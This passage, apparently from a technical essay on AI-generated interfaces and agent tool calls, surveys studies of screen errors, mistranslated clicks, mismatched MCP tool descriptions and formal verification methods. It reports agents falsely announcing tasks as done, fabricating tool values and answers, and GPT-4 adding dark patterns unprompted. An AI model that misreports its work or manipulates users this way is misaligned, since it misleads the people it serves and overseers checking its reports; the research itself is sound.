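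Errors like this are hard to find without using the screen. Peng and colleagues had a model judge 240 results, half of them good and half bad. With all the evidence, the model agreed with human judges in 87.5% of cases. Without the record of someone operating the screen, agreement fell to 55.0%, close to guessing. The model still had the screenshot and the source code in those cases.

The data may also be wrong before the model starts generating the screen. If the newspaper offers no tool for looking up its price, a computer-use agent may have to read the price from the website. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 335 confirmed failures from 40 open-source applications that let agents work this way. In these cases, the agent's view of the task had diverged from the live screen. In 119 of them, the software behaved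 wrongly without signalling a fault. A panel that relied on such a reading could look normal while showing the wrong price.

### What user ratings leave out

*Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) reports much more encouraging results, but on different measures. Raters compared pages that Google's system had generated for about 90 prompts with other kinds of answer. They preferred the generated page to an ordinary formatted text answer in 82.8% of comparisons. Pages by human web developers did better, winning 50.0% of comparisons against the generated pages and losing 35.3%. The paper also reports no output errors with Gemini 3 or the Gemini 2.5 models. Its examples of errors are faults in a page's code.

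Preference is a reasonable measure for a page that explains fractals, one of Leviathan and colleagues' examples, but a poor one for a screen that shows a bank balance, because raters can't prefer the correct balance unless they know what it is. Leviathan and colleagues didn't measure whether the calculations were right or whether people could complete a task. GPT-5's sales tool might have done well in their evaluation, since it ran without errors and looked complete.

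A page can load and still not work. In *WebUIProof*, Tsai, Mao and colleagues (2026) had an agent click, type and drag on pages generated by eight models, most of them from 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 did best on general web pages, where 35% of its pages passed every test, another 35% loaded but failed at least one, and the rest didn't load.

None of these studies covers GPT-6, the model behind Intelligent UI, so the evidence on that product is anecdotal. When Pathak asked for help with brewing coffee, ChatGPT built a guide with presets, adjustable recipes, a timer and a journal for tasting notes. The guide looked impressive, but the timer didn't work, even after ChatGPT rebuilt the entire guide. The cause is unclear. *I-WebGenBench* (2026) traces most unresponsive controls in generated scientific apps to missing code for handling the user's actions, not to problems with drawing the page.

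A timer that doesn't run is easy to notice. The journal was more misleading because it accepted notes as usual but kept them only for the current session, so a user might not find out until they came back to look for their notes. Pathak also asked for a Formula 1 app, which showed the schedule and the top of the standings but didn't update itself. There was a notice about this in small text at the end, but it helps only if the user reads it and remembers it the following week.

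People can't always tell how much a generated screen is supposed to do. Sawicki, Leś and colleagues (2026), in *Qualitative Evaluation of LLM-Designed GUI*, asked experts to assess 27 mock-ups from models available in early 2025. Some had send buttons and filters that did nothing. The experts didn't know how interactive the mock-ups were meant to be, so they couldn't decide whether this was a serious error or an acceptable shortcut. Someone typing notes into a temporary journal faces much the same uncertainty, but with their own data at risk.

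### Screens with no system behind them

A tester can compare the subscriptions panel with the real accounts. Some research prototypes don't allow this check because the model makes up both the screen and the system behind it.

*Simulating a neural operating system with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite* (Shin, Eslami and Sewak, 2025) describes a simulated desktop in which a language model writes each screen from scratch. When the user clicks "Save Note", the model receives the text of the note, the button's identifier and the words on the button, which it would not receive in A2UI. It may also receive a record of recent actions. It then generates the next screen. There is no file system to save the note in, and a user who opens the same folder twice may find completely different contents.

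In the notation of the faithfulness equation, there is no state `s` for `get` to read, so a screen can't misreport the system's state, but it can contradict earlier screens. Shin and colleagues' software can optionally store each screen and show it again when the user returns, so that a folder looks the same on the second visit. But a note that the user saved in the meantime would presumably be missing, because the software stored only the screen and not a folder.

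Shin and colleagues give no accuracy figures. Rivard, Sun and colleagues (2025) give some in *NeuralOS* for a model that predicts the screen as a series of images. They trained it on recordings of a real Linux desktop, so they could compare its predictions with what the desktop actually showed. On average, the predicted cursor was off by less than two pixels horizontally and less than two vertically. For larger changes, such as an application opening, the prediction fell into the correct category, out of 73, 37.7% of the time. Always guessing the most common category would have been right 1.4% of the time. Some of the mismatches may have been differences in timing rather than wrong responses.

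Rivard and colleagues also tested whether NeuralOS kept a new folder after the file manager was closed and reopened. The folder was still there in 52% to 62% of cases, depending on the delay. In control runs where no folder had been created, the model showed one no more than 3% of the time. Yet people who watched clips of NeuralOS and the real desktop side by side, for up to 20 seconds, did only slightly better than chance at telling them apart.

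Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues want a model to eventually replace the whole computer (*Neural Computers*, 2026). Their desktop prototype reached 98.7% cursor accuracy after they trained it on images of the cursor. They also compared its images with real recordings over the 15 frames after each click, scroll or keypress. The best version scored 0.863 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. These tests used recorded actions, so nobody was operating the prototype live.

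Similarity scores can hide errors in text. Zhuge and colleagues found that very small text blurred while the scores stayed high, because most of the image was background. A separate prototype for text commands got 54% of characters right and 31% of lines exactly right. It answered 4% of simple arithmetic problems correctly. More helpful prompts raised this to 83%, but Zhuge and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to the prompts, which can include hints or even the answer, and not to the model doing the arithmetic.

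A model of this kind could draw a convincing bank statement, but the digits would be predictions of what such a statement usually contains. For the statement to be reliable, the figures would have to come from the bank and reach the screen unchanged, as they do in conventional software.

### Misleading design that nobody requested

A screen can also mislead even when every figure on it is correct. A dark pattern is a design that steers people toward choices they wouldn't otherwise make. *Deception at Scale* (2025) summarizes an experiment in which Krauß and colleagues asked GPT-4 for websites that would make visitors more likely to buy a product or sign up for a newsletter. Every website contained at least one dark pattern, and GPT-4 gave no warning about any of them.

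The prompts included a request for more sales but not for deception. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and someone who only asks to see their subscriptions gives the model no incentive to increase sales. But the company behind an assistant could also tell it to promote certain offers, and the user wouldn't see that instruction.

Asking a model to clean up a page afterwards is unreliable. *Deception at Scale* cites a test in which GPT-4o had to make parts of websites less manipulative. It removed the code associated with possible dark patterns in 45% of cases and sometimes added new ones.

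The faithfulness equation gives no protection here. Suppose the subscriptions panel has a small box below the newspaper's "Pause" button, already ticked, which switches the user to a discounted annual plan when the pause ends. The user doesn't notice the box and clicks "Pause". The event correctly records the box as ticked, and the translator carries out both instructions. The resulting accounts match the panel in every detail, but the user has unknowingly committed to another year of the newspaper.

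## Errors in turning the click into an operation, and their precedents in UI automation

The wrong operation can run even when the subscriptions panel is accurate and the user reads it correctly. Each step between the click and the newspaper's records can lose or alter part of what the button indicated.

### The event leaves out part of the label

Suppose the newspaper's button is labelled "Pause until 20 December". Clicking it could still send a `pause_subscription` event with only the newspaper's name and price attached. A2UI's guide describes an event's values as a hand-picked subset of the data behind the screen, and the model picks them. If the model put the date in the label but didn't add it to the event, the date never leaves the user's device. Sending the screen's whole data model with each message wouldn't help, because the date is only in the button's text.

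The translator then has to get an end date from somewhere else. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, summarizes NoisyToolBench, a 2024 study of incomplete instructions. When a request lacked a value that the tool required, models tended to make up a plausible one instead of asking. A 30-day pause from 5 December would be a plausible guess, but it would leave the user without a newspaper for two weeks after they got home.

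Nobody seems to have measured how often labels and events differ in this way on generated screens. Measuring this shouldn't be difficult, since the model writes both and a developer could collect the pairs.

### A value ends up in the wrong field

*VoiceAgentBench* (2025), a test of voice assistants, includes a request for supermarkets near the user's destination, Mumbai. The model chose the right tool but entered "Maharashtra", Mumbai's state, as the city. Software that checks only the format of a call would accept this because both names are text.

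Most errors in tool calls now seem to be of this kind. A tool's schema lists its fields and the type of value each one takes. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Getting the Parameters Right*, found that only 2.1% of failed calls by seven leading models violated the schema. The rest were valid calls with wrong values. Models often took a value from the wrong field of an earlier result, or from the wrong item in a list, the mistake that would pause cloud storage instead of the newspaper. On NESTFUL, a benchmark of tool calls, Claude Opus 4.7 filled in every value correctly in only 33.4% of calls when given no examples.

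*Agent Seer* (2026) reports a similar gap for a system that generates tool-use scenarios from specifications. The system chose the right tool in 77% of records but got all the arguments right in only 42%.

These tasks are harder than pausing a newspaper. Yu and colleagues' own benchmark comes from cloud networking, where a single call may contain lists inside objects inside other lists. A "Pause" button needs little more than the provider's name, which A2UI's renderer copies without a model. The risk is greater if a model has to reconstruct the call from an English sentence, or if the newspaper's tool requires an account number that isn't on the panel.

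A value can also be wrong because of what it means to the organization that receives it. In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark of office work, some tasks required the agent to link an article to a record and mark it as applied. The agent created the link but left out the marking or put it in the wrong field, so checking only that the link existed would not have revealed the error.

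When a computer-use agent turns the user's click into an operation, the effect of a control can also depend on how the agent reached it. *From Imperative to Declarative* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example from Microsoft Word, where the same color picker opens from the font, outline and underline menus. An agent trying to make text blue will color the outline instead if it opens the picker from the outline menu.

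### Earlier conversation changes the meaning

In the usual A2UI arrangement, the model receives the click as a hidden query and interprets it in the context of the conversation. If the user complained earlier about paying for newspapers they never read, the model might treat "Pause" as a first step towards cancelling and cancel the subscription instead of pausing it.

Removing the conversation would prevent this error but make others more likely. If the user had mentioned coming home on 20 December, the model could use the conversation to supply the date missing from the event. A safer arrangement might let the model use the conversation to fill in missing details but not to change the operation named on the button.

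There is little direct evidence on this error. The closest comes from *Experience Rot* (2026), which tested agents whose previous experience of a tool was out of date. In one set of 350 runs, the agents had access to complete documentation, but 281 still began by using the tool the old way. Of the 184 that didn't then check the result, 183 failed. These agents were wrong about how a tool worked, not about what a user wanted, but in both cases earlier information outweighs a current instruction.

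### The model picks the wrong tool

*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) divides wrong tool choices into three types. A model may call a tool that doesn't exist, choose one unrelated to the request, or confuse two similar tools, for example by calling `send_sms` when the user wanted an email. The software has a chance to report an error when the tool doesn't exist, but a similar tool runs normally and does something close to what the user asked, as `cancel_subscription` does in the newspaper example.

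Models differ in how readily they take that risk. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) includes an error analysis in which wrong tools accounted for 8.02% for Gemini 2.0 Thinking and 24.07% for Grok 4, while refusals accounted for 24.56% for Gemini and 3.72% for Grok. Both models are now old, but developers still have to choose between these errors. For a panel that can spend money or close accounts, a refusal usually does less harm than a wrong tool.

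A model may also switch tools after its first choice fails. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* describes an agent that couldn't update a record and created a new one instead. If an agent did this when the user changed the newspaper's delivery address, it might open a second subscription at the new address, and the user would pay £18 a month for two copies.

### The tool doesn't match its description

A model chooses an MCP tool by its name, its schema and a description in ordinary language. It normally can't see the tool's code, and MCP doesn't check whether the description is accurate.

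Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared the descriptions and code of 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. They counted a tool as inconsistent if it did something different from what its description said, if the description was too vague to show what it did, or if it had an effect that the description didn't disclose. Their software collected the code behind each tool and asked a language model once whether the code and description were consistent and once whether they were inconsistent. If the two answers disagreed, the model was used again to settle the disagreement.

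It found 1,907 inconsistent tools, 9.93% of the total. They came from 775 servers, 35% of those in the study. Another 2,170 tools had no description.

The researchers checked 400 of these verdicts by hand. Eight of the 200 tools that the software had judged inconsistent were consistent, and five of the 200 that it had cleared were inconsistent. The software cleared about eight times as many tools as it flagged, so at those rates it would have missed several hundred inconsistent tools and wrongly flagged fewer than a hundred. The true share of inconsistent tools would then be between 11% and 12%.

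Not all of these mismatches would harm anyone. In the most common type, at 35.4% of cases, the code did less than described. Sometimes the missing part was a safeguard. A tool for placing orders on the MAX exchange was described as asking for the user's explicit approval first, but its code submitted the order immediately. Undisclosed side effects made up 24.8% of cases. Shi and colleagues also found a tool that was described as converting PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service.

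Servers with three or more inconsistent tools made up 8.27% of the sample but accounted for 60.3% of the cases. A host that reviewed servers before allowing them could therefore exclude many inconsistent tools by rejecting relatively few servers.

*Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared the code of 10,240 servers with their README and manifest files, which describe a software package as a whole. In about 13% of servers, these files covered less than 80% of what the code could do. One server's documentation described access to a brokerage's trading interface but didn't mention the functions that submit and cancel orders. Severe mismatches were largely absent among the most popular servers.

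The 13% and the 35% measure different things. Li and colleagues ignored described behavior that the code didn't implement, and they graded each server as a whole. A README is mainly for the person who installs the server, so a function missing from it may mislead that person without misleading the model. Both studies warn that a malicious developer could exploit such a mismatch, but a developer can also cause one by changing the code and forgetting to update the description.

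### The system changes after the screen appears

The accounts can change while the user is still looking at the panel. A computer-use agent adds a shorter delay, because it takes a screenshot and then spends several seconds deciding what to do before it clicks. The screen may have changed by then.

*Atomicity for Agents* (2026) attributes the problem to browsers, which give agents no way to check a page and click on it in a single step. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) points out that for files, operating systems can lock the file or combine the check and the action. An attacker who controls part of a page could change it between the check and the click, but ordinary pages also change without an attack.

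In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) measured how often the screen changes between an agent's screenshot and its action. In 100 desktop tasks, it changed noticeably in 17.4% of steps. Most of these changes were away from the agent's target, and the area around the target changed in only 1.2% of actions that had one. On web pages with moving content, such as live dashboards and games, the target changed before 15.9% of actions. This fell to 3.6% when the software checked the target just before acting and cancelled the action if the target had changed.

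In one of the games, the agent had to click a cyan square. The squares rotated during the 5.8 seconds the agent took to produce the click, which would have landed on an orange square if the software hadn't cancelled it. The same error could happen on a banking page if a list of payees reordered itself while the agent was deciding.

A new screenshot may not be enough, because many agents also read a text version of the page's structure. Software may capture that text moments before the screenshot, so the two can disagree. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 42 such cases from 11 live websites, mostly involving clocks, counters and price tickers. Four openly available models followed the outdated text in 38% to 88% of cases, although they read the value correctly when given only the image. People given both sources in a related test followed the wrong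 text 3% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also introduced a conflict at the first step of short browser tasks and gave the models accurate information afterwards. On tasks that normally took two or more steps, models that followed the wrong text at the first step recovered at most 3% of the time. The models had only 7 to 30 billion parameters, so larger ones may recover more often. But the larger of the two Qwen models was worse than the smaller at choosing between conflicting text and pixels.

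### Earlier systems that redirected clicks

Researchers were putting new interfaces on existing applications well before language models could generate interfaces. *Genie* (Swearngin, Ko and Fogarty, 2017) presented a system for people who needed or preferred to operate a website differently, such as by speech or by keyboard instead of mouse. Genie searched a page's code for the functions that respond to clicks and other input. It analyzed the code and monitored it as it ran to determine which commands the page offered, what input each one required and when it was available. It could then list the commands in a new interface and trigger the original function when the user chose one.

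Running the website's own code has a large advantage over having a model translate the click, because a command chosen by voice then has the same effect as one chosen with the mouse. The weak point is the command's name in the new interface. Some pages send every click to one general function, and many contain compressed code with function names such as `a` or `t`. In those cases, software can detect a command but may be unable to give it a meaningful name.

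Zhang, Ross and colleagues (2017) did something similar for phones in *Interaction Proxies for Runtime Repair and Enhancement of Mobile Application Accessibility*. An interaction proxy is a layer between an Android app and its user. It reads the app's screen through Android's accessibility functions, replaces or adds to parts of it, and passes the user's input to the original controls. For instance, a proxy can give a spoken label to a button that has none, without changing the app.

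The proxy has to recognize which screen the app is displaying and which button is which. Android apps don't always give their controls unique identifiers, and an update can move or rename the controls. If the proxy then attaches the label "Archive" to the delete button, a blind user who relies on the label may not discover the mistake until the message is gone.

*Geno* (2020) added voice commands to existing websites. A developer could demonstrate a command by clicking through it once, and Geno would repeat the clicks later. It found each element again by its type and its position in the page's code. *Geno* acknowledges that this may fail on pages that a program generates or rearranges. *Interface Quilt* (2026) combines computer-use agents with generated interfaces to modify existing applications.

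### Why recorded tests break

Software testers have much more data on replayed clicks. A record-and-replay tool records a tester's actions on a website once, then repeats them on every new version. *Why Do Record/Replay Tests of Web Applications Break?* (Hammoudi, Rothermel and Tonella, 2016) studied 453 versions of popular web applications and found 1,065 test breakages.

Almost 74% of the breakages involved locators, the descriptions that a test uses to find elements on a page. A locator that specifies the button with the identifier `submit` stops working if a developer changes that identifier, and one that specifies the second button in the third row stops working if someone adds a row above it. Other causes included input values that the application no longer accepted, page reloads, expired sessions and pop-up boxes.

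Testers call a test flaky if it passes on one run and fails on the next with the same code. *An Empirical Analysis of UI-Based Flaky Tests* (Romano, Song and colleagues, 2021) examined 235 such tests from 62 web and Android projects. About 45% were flaky because they didn't wait properly for events such as data arriving or an animation finishing. The other main causes were differences between the systems running the tests, problems with the testing tools and faulty logic in the tests.

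### Lessons for generated interfaces

The data on locators suggest that a control should refer to its target by a stable identifier. The A2UI button in the subscriptions example refers to the newspaper as position 3 in a list, which is as fragile as a locator for the third row. A2UI allows fixed values in an event, so the button could send the newspaper's account number instead.

Identifiers also help computer-use agents. Wang, Li and Chen gave each control in Word, Excel and PowerPoint an identifier that also determines the route to it, so the identifier for blue text differs from the one for blue underlining. The model names a control, and ordinary code performs the clicks. The success rate was 29.6 percentage points higher than that of a leading agent that worked through the normal screen. About 81% of the remaining failures were in planning, such as misunderstanding the task, rather than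 in finding or operating controls. A stable identifier helps software find the pause button, but the model can still be wrong about whether the user wants to pause.

Flaky tests show why waiting for a known state is better than waiting for a fixed time. In Su and colleagues' desktop tests, half the screens settled within 1.22 seconds of an action, but the slowest 1% took more than 15.8 seconds. A fixed wait long enough for the slowest screens wastes time on almost all the others.

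The software also has to distinguish important changes from harmless ones. Su and colleagues tried the method from *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, which compares pixels before each click and cancels the click if too many have changed. On the pages with moving content, the agent's success rate fell from 39.5% to 33.3%, partly because harmless updates looked like important changes. A small model trained to tell them apart raised the rate to 44.2%. Even a perfect model would miss a change to the newspaper's price or terms that never appeared on the panel.

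Stopping when the target is ambiguous is also useful. Some testing tools report an error if a locator matches two buttons, even though clicking the first one would often work. A translator could likewise stop if the user has two newspaper subscriptions and the event doesn't specify which one. Fixed code can enforce this rule before the model selects a subscription.

The comparison with testing has limits. A tester writes down the expected result and can run a flaky test a hundred times to see how often it fails. A generated panel has no expected result unless someone adds one, and users can't reasonably repeat a real action, such as paying a bill, to check that the button is reliable.

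The larger difference is in what happens after an error. A script that can't find the "Pause" button usually halts, and somebody has to repair it. A model may find another way to continue and then report success. In *Experience Rot*, 348 runs with complete documentation and out-of-date experience failed, and 347 of them ended with a message that the task was done. (The researchers identified these messages by words such as "updated" and "completed".)

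Recovering from a failure is harder for the model when the tool doesn't return an error message. *SilentProbe* (2026) studied online services that can return an empty result for a search term they don't accept. Of 94 runs that ended with an empty result, the model tried a different term in only 11, and none of those attempts found anything. The model could only guess at synonyms, because the service gave no indication of which terms it accepted.

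Clear error messages seem to make agents less likely to make up answers. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents received incomplete or garbled data from tools that appeared to have worked. In 91% of these runs, the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended with a made-up answer. When the tool refused access outright, the rate was 11% to 15%. The newspaper could similarly answer a request to pause with an error stating that pausing is unavailable and that rejoining after a cancellation costs £14. The translator could still cancel, but it could show the user the fee first.

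## Checking the translation with formal methods

An error message from the newspaper helps only if the translator reacts to it sensibly, and a language model may cancel anyway. Formal methods offer stronger protection. An engineer describes a system in logic or mathematics and states a property it should have. A program then tries to prove that the property holds in every case the description allows, whereas testing covers only the cases somebody tries. But the proof applies only to the description, so if the description omits the newspaper's £14 fee, the proof won't account for it.

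### Schema validation

The weakest formal check compares an event or tool call with its schema. Suppose the schemas for `pause_subscription` and `cancel_subscription` both require a provider, given as text, and a price, given as a number. The user has clicked "Pause" beside the newspaper.

| Message | Result |
|---|---|
| `pause_subscription`, no provider | Rejected |
| `pause_subscription`, newspaper, "nine" | Rejected |
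| `pause_subscription`, newspaper, 9 | Accepted |
| `pause_subscription`, cloud storage, 10 | Accepted |
| `cancel_subscription`, newspaper, 9 | Accepted |

The validator has proved that all three accepted messages are well formed, but two would do something the user didn't ask for. A developer can tighten the schema by listing the four permitted providers, which would catch a misspelled name, but cloud storage would still pass because it is one of the four. This check would also have missed almost all the failed tool calls that Yu and colleagues studied.

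### Comparing the machine with the user's idea of it

To check meaning, a program needs a description of what the user expects. Researchers have applied formal methods to people's use of machines since the mid-1980s, often with aircraft in mind. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu review this work in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*. They explain that it is needed because failures often come from hard-to-anticipate interactions between parts of a system, including its operator.

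Degani and Heymann (2002), in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction*, use two state machines. A state machine lists the states that something can be in and the events that move it from one state to another. One of the two describes the real machine. The other, the user model, describes what the user thinks the machine does. A program runs them side by side and looks for three kinds of mismatch:

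- In an error state, the machine is in one mode and the user thinks it is in another.
- In a blocking state, the machine accepts an action that the user model doesn't include, so the user doesn't know it is available.
- In an augmenting state, the user model includes an action that the machine won't accept.

The music subscription can show all three. Suppose the provider allows each customer one pause of 30 days, which the customer can extend once by another 30. The real subscription then has four states:

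| State | What the user can do | What happens by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh (£12 a month, pause available) | Pause | Nothing |
| Paused (no charge) | Resume or extend | Becomes Used after 30 days |
| Extended (no charge) | Resume | Becomes Used after 30 more days |
| Used (£12 a month, no pause left) | Nothing | Nothing |

Resuming also leads to Used. The generated panel has a "Pause" button that changes to "Resume" after a click, so the user probably has a simpler model with two states, On and Off. The program starts with the pair Fresh and On, then follows every possible step until it finds no new pairs. Of the eight conceivable pairs, it can reach four:

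| Real state | User's model | How they got there | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | On | Starting point | None |
| Paused | Off | User clicks "Pause" | Blocking: the user doesn't know about extending |
| Used | On | User clicks "Resume" | Augmenting: the user expects to be able to pause again |
| Used | Off | 30 days pass | Error: the user is paying £12 a month without knowing it |

The last pair is also augmenting, since the user still expects "Resume" to do something. Every click on this panel could satisfy the faithfulness equation and the most serious mistake could still occur, because it happens when nobody is clicking.

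### The smallest correct interface

In *Formal Analysis and Automatic Generation of User Interfaces* (2007), Heymann and Degani reverse the procedure. Their algorithm starts with the machine and the distinctions that matter for the user's task, and generates the smallest correct interface by merging states the user never needs to tell apart.

Combéfis and Pecheur (2009), in *A Bisimulation-Based Approach to the Analysis of Human-Computer Interaction*, build on this work and define a property they call full control. They divide events into commands, which the user gives, and observations, which the machine produces and the user can notice. A user model allows full control if two conditions hold after every sequence of events that both the machine and the model can follow:

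```
commands(user model) = commands(machine)
observations(machine) ⊆ observations(user model)
```

The first line rules out both blocking and augmenting states. The second is looser, so users may expect an observation that never comes, but the machine must not produce one that their model doesn't allow. Full control doesn't rule out error states, so Combéfis and Pecheur add a separate requirement that the user model always predict the machine's current mode. The two requirements are largely independent, since someone can know exactly which buttons work and still be wrong about whether they are paying.

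One of their examples, taken from Heymann and Degani, is the gearbox of a large vehicle. It has eight internal states grouped into three levels: low, medium and high. A driver who tracks only the level can't predict what pushing the lever up will do, because from low it may lead to medium or high, depending on the gear. The smallest model that allows full control has five states, three of them for the low level.

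The reduction is often much larger. Combéfis and Pecheur modelled an air conditioner with 154 states and 885 transitions, and their program reduced it to a user model with 27 states and 150 transitions. It merged states that differed only in fan speed or air swing. It kept the temperature setting because the "up" and "down" buttons were unavailable at the ends of the scale, and the user had to know when this would happen. *State Event Models for the Formal Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions*, a later paper by Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and Pecheur, describes applying the framework to a realistic model of an autopilot.

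For the music panel, no user model allows full control as long as the pause ends silently. After the user clicks "Pause", the subscription may still accept "Resume" or may already be in the Used state, and the user can't tell which. The panel could fix this by displaying "Paused until 4 January" or showing a notice when payments restart. The user then needs a model with four states, or three if the panel doesn't offer the extension.

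### A known autopilot confusion

In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) tried a similar comparison on a problem that had already occurred. In a NASA study, 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators. One captain set the autopilot to climb to 5,000 feet and stop there. Near that altitude, the autopilot switched to a mode for leveling off smoothly, which switched off the altitude limit. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which took the autopilot out of the leveling mode. With no limit in force, the aircraft climbed past 5,000 feet. "Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said, and leveled off at about 5,500 feet.

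Rushby reduced the autopilot to two variables, its current climbing mode and whether the altitude limit was armed. The pilot's model had only one, whether the aircraft would stop at the chosen altitude. The two should always agree:

```
pilot expects a stop = (limit is armed or autopilot is leveling off)
```

He then used model checking, in which a program explores every reachable state and reports the steps that lead to any violation. The program, Murφ, found the captain's mistake in 0.24 seconds on a 400 MHz computer. The mistake took three steps: arming the limit, approaching the altitude, and changing the rate of climb.

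Two other researchers, Leveson and Palmer, had analyzed the same incident by hand and proposed a repair. When Rushby put their repair into his model, Murφ found a new problem. If the pilot told the aircraft to hold its current altitude during the climb, the autopilot dropped the limit, though the pilot would expect it to stay armed. Rushby fixed that, and Murφ found another problem. If the pilot pressed the button again to cancel the limit after the aircraft had begun leveling off, the aircraft would still stop at the old altitude. After one more change, Murφ explored all seven reachable states and found no errors.

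Rushby knew about the captain's mistake in advance, so finding it shows only that the method can express this kind of problem. The mistake in the repaired design is better evidence for the method, because Leveson and Palmer hadn't reported it. Rushby also says he has no idea whether his description matches the real autopilot.

He then modeled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that could reverse the pilot's belief at any moment, and Murφ found many errors. Next he added a light showing whether the limit was armed and had the pilot look at it before each action. Murφ still found many errors, because the pilot could be wrong between actions. When he checked for agreement only just after the pilot acts, the only time he considered it important, Murφ reported no errors. A generated panel could likewise reread the accounts before each click, though the user would still have to look.

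The speed is encouraging for generated interfaces, since a host has only a few seconds to check a panel before displaying it. Writing the two models is the harder part. Rushby could use a published account of the autopilot's behavior and had time to think about what pilots believe. Someone would have to do similar work for a panel that has only just been generated.

### Checking each translation separately

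A panel can pass these checks and still send its events to a language model, which might translate the same click differently next time. Nobody knows how to prove that a general-purpose language model will always translate correctly. Compilers, which turn source code into lower-level code, pose an easier version of this problem. Proving a compiler correct is possible in principle but extremely complex, and even a minor revision means redoing the proof.

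In *Translation Validation* (1998), Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed checking each translation instead of the translator. After every run of the compiler, an analyzer compares the source code with the output. If the output correctly implements the source, the analyzer produces a proof. Otherwise it produces a counterexample, a scenario in which the two behave differently. A second program then checks the proof, which should catch any error the analyzer made in it. This checker can be so simple that it is almost "verifiable by inspection", so nobody has to trust the compiler.

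Pnueli and colleagues give the example of a program that reads a number, counts down to one and then reads another. Each count is a single step in the source language, but the compiled code takes several smaller steps, and its variables are temporarily out of date. They therefore compare the two programs only at one chosen point in each cycle, where the variables should agree again. A computer-use agent clicking through the newspaper's website would need a similar check, because the site passes through half-completed forms that match nothing on the panel. The comparison should be made at the end, unless an earlier step is irreversible.

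Necula (2000), in *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*, applied the method to the GNU C compiler. His software compared the program before and after each stage of compilation and needed no help from the compiler.

This suits a language model well. The check doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer, so it still works when a new version is released. Each answer gets its own check, so the model can give different answers on different days. A tool call is also usually far shorter than a compiled program, so there is less to check.

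The comparison is difficult because the word "Pause", unlike source code, has no exact meaning. Pnueli and colleagues require a common framework for describing both sides of the comparison and an exact definition of a correct implementation. For a generated panel, the faithfulness equation and a list of consequences could provide that definition, but someone has to write it out for each kind of event.

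### One event, worked through

For the newspaper's "Pause" button, the definition could have three parts: a precondition that must be true before the operation, a postcondition that must be true afterwards, and a frame condition that specifies what must not change. Here `p` is the provider the user clicked on, and a prime mark (`'`) indicates a value after the operation.

```
event:          pause(p)
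precondition:   status[p] = active
postcondition:  status'[p] = paused  and  monthly_charge'[p] = 0
frame:          fee_to_resume'[p] = fee_to_resume[p],
                and nothing changes at any other provider
```

The checker also needs a description of what each available operation does. For cancelling the newspaper, it would be:

```
cancel_subscription(newspaper):
  status' = closed,  monthly_charge' = 0,  fee_to_resume' = 14
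```

Before anything runs, the checker inserts the effects of the proposed operation into the definition:

| Proposed operation | Postcondition | Frame condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause cloud storage | Fails: the newspaper is still active | Fails: another provider's account changes | Blocked |
| Cancel the newspaper | Fails: the status is closed, not paused | Fails: the fee rises from £0 to £14 | Blocked |
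| Do nothing | Fails: the newspaper is still active | Holds | User told that pausing isn't possible |
| Pause the newspaper, if it allowed this | Holds | Holds | Runs |

If the postcondition had been the looser "no further payments", cancelling the newspaper would have satisfied it, and only the frame condition would have caught the £14.

A frame condition can list either what must stay the same or what may change. The one above lists what must stay the same, so it misses any side effect its author didn't think of, such as the loss of a loyalty discount. When Pnueli and colleagues describe the compiled code, they list the variables that each step may change and state that all the others keep their values. This catches the lost discount, but it also blocks a harmless pause that records today's date, unless someone has added the date to the list. The stricter version is probably better for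 an account with money in it, since a wrongly blocked pause harms the user less than an unexpected charge.

Because the account can change after the check, the provider would ideally test the precondition itself as part of the operation.

### VeriSafe Agent

*Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriSafe Agent, a system that makes a comparable check on computer-use agents operating phone apps. A language model, GPT-4o, translates the user's instruction into logical rules once, at the start of the task. Ordinary code then compares the agent's actions with the rules.

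One example is the instruction to reserve restaurant R before 7 p.m. today, or do nothing if it isn't available. In slightly simplified form, the rules are:

```
name = R and date = today and time < 19:00 and available      → Reserve
Reserve and success                                           → Done
name = R and date = today and time < 19:00 and not available  → Done
```

The app's developer declares which facts matter, such as the restaurant's name and the time, and adds code to the relevant buttons. When the agent presses one, the code first reports what the press would change, and the app makes the change only if it passes the check. If the agent has selected restaurant S, the condition `name = R` is false, so the agent can't make the reservation.

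An action that breaks a rule halfway through a task may still be correct. For example, an agent buying three apples may have to add them to the cart one at a time. VeriSafe Agent therefore only warns the agent in these cases, and the agent can go ahead by repeating the action. For critical actions, such as making a reservation, all the conditions must hold, and the agent can't get past the check by repeating the action.

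The rules also go through two checks before use. Fixed code rejects rules that make no sense, such as one that checks whether a restaurant name is greater than 100. A language model then translates the rules back into English, and a second model compares the result with the original instruction.

Lee and colleagues tested VeriSafe Agent on 300 instructions in 18 apps. Half came with a correct sequence of actions. For the other half, the researchers changed a detail of the instruction so that the actions no longer matched it, for example by replacing top-selling books with newly released ones. VeriSafe Agent judged between 94.3% and 98.33% of cases correctly, depending on the version. The best version missed one of the 150 mismatches (0.7%) and wrongly objected to four of the 150 correct sequences (2.7%). That version could draw on a stored list of relevant conditions collected from earlier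 successful tasks.

In a separate test of 25 difficult tasks, the agent completed 10 on its own. With feedback from VeriSafe Agent about which conditions it hadn't met, it completed 19, or 23 with the stored list.

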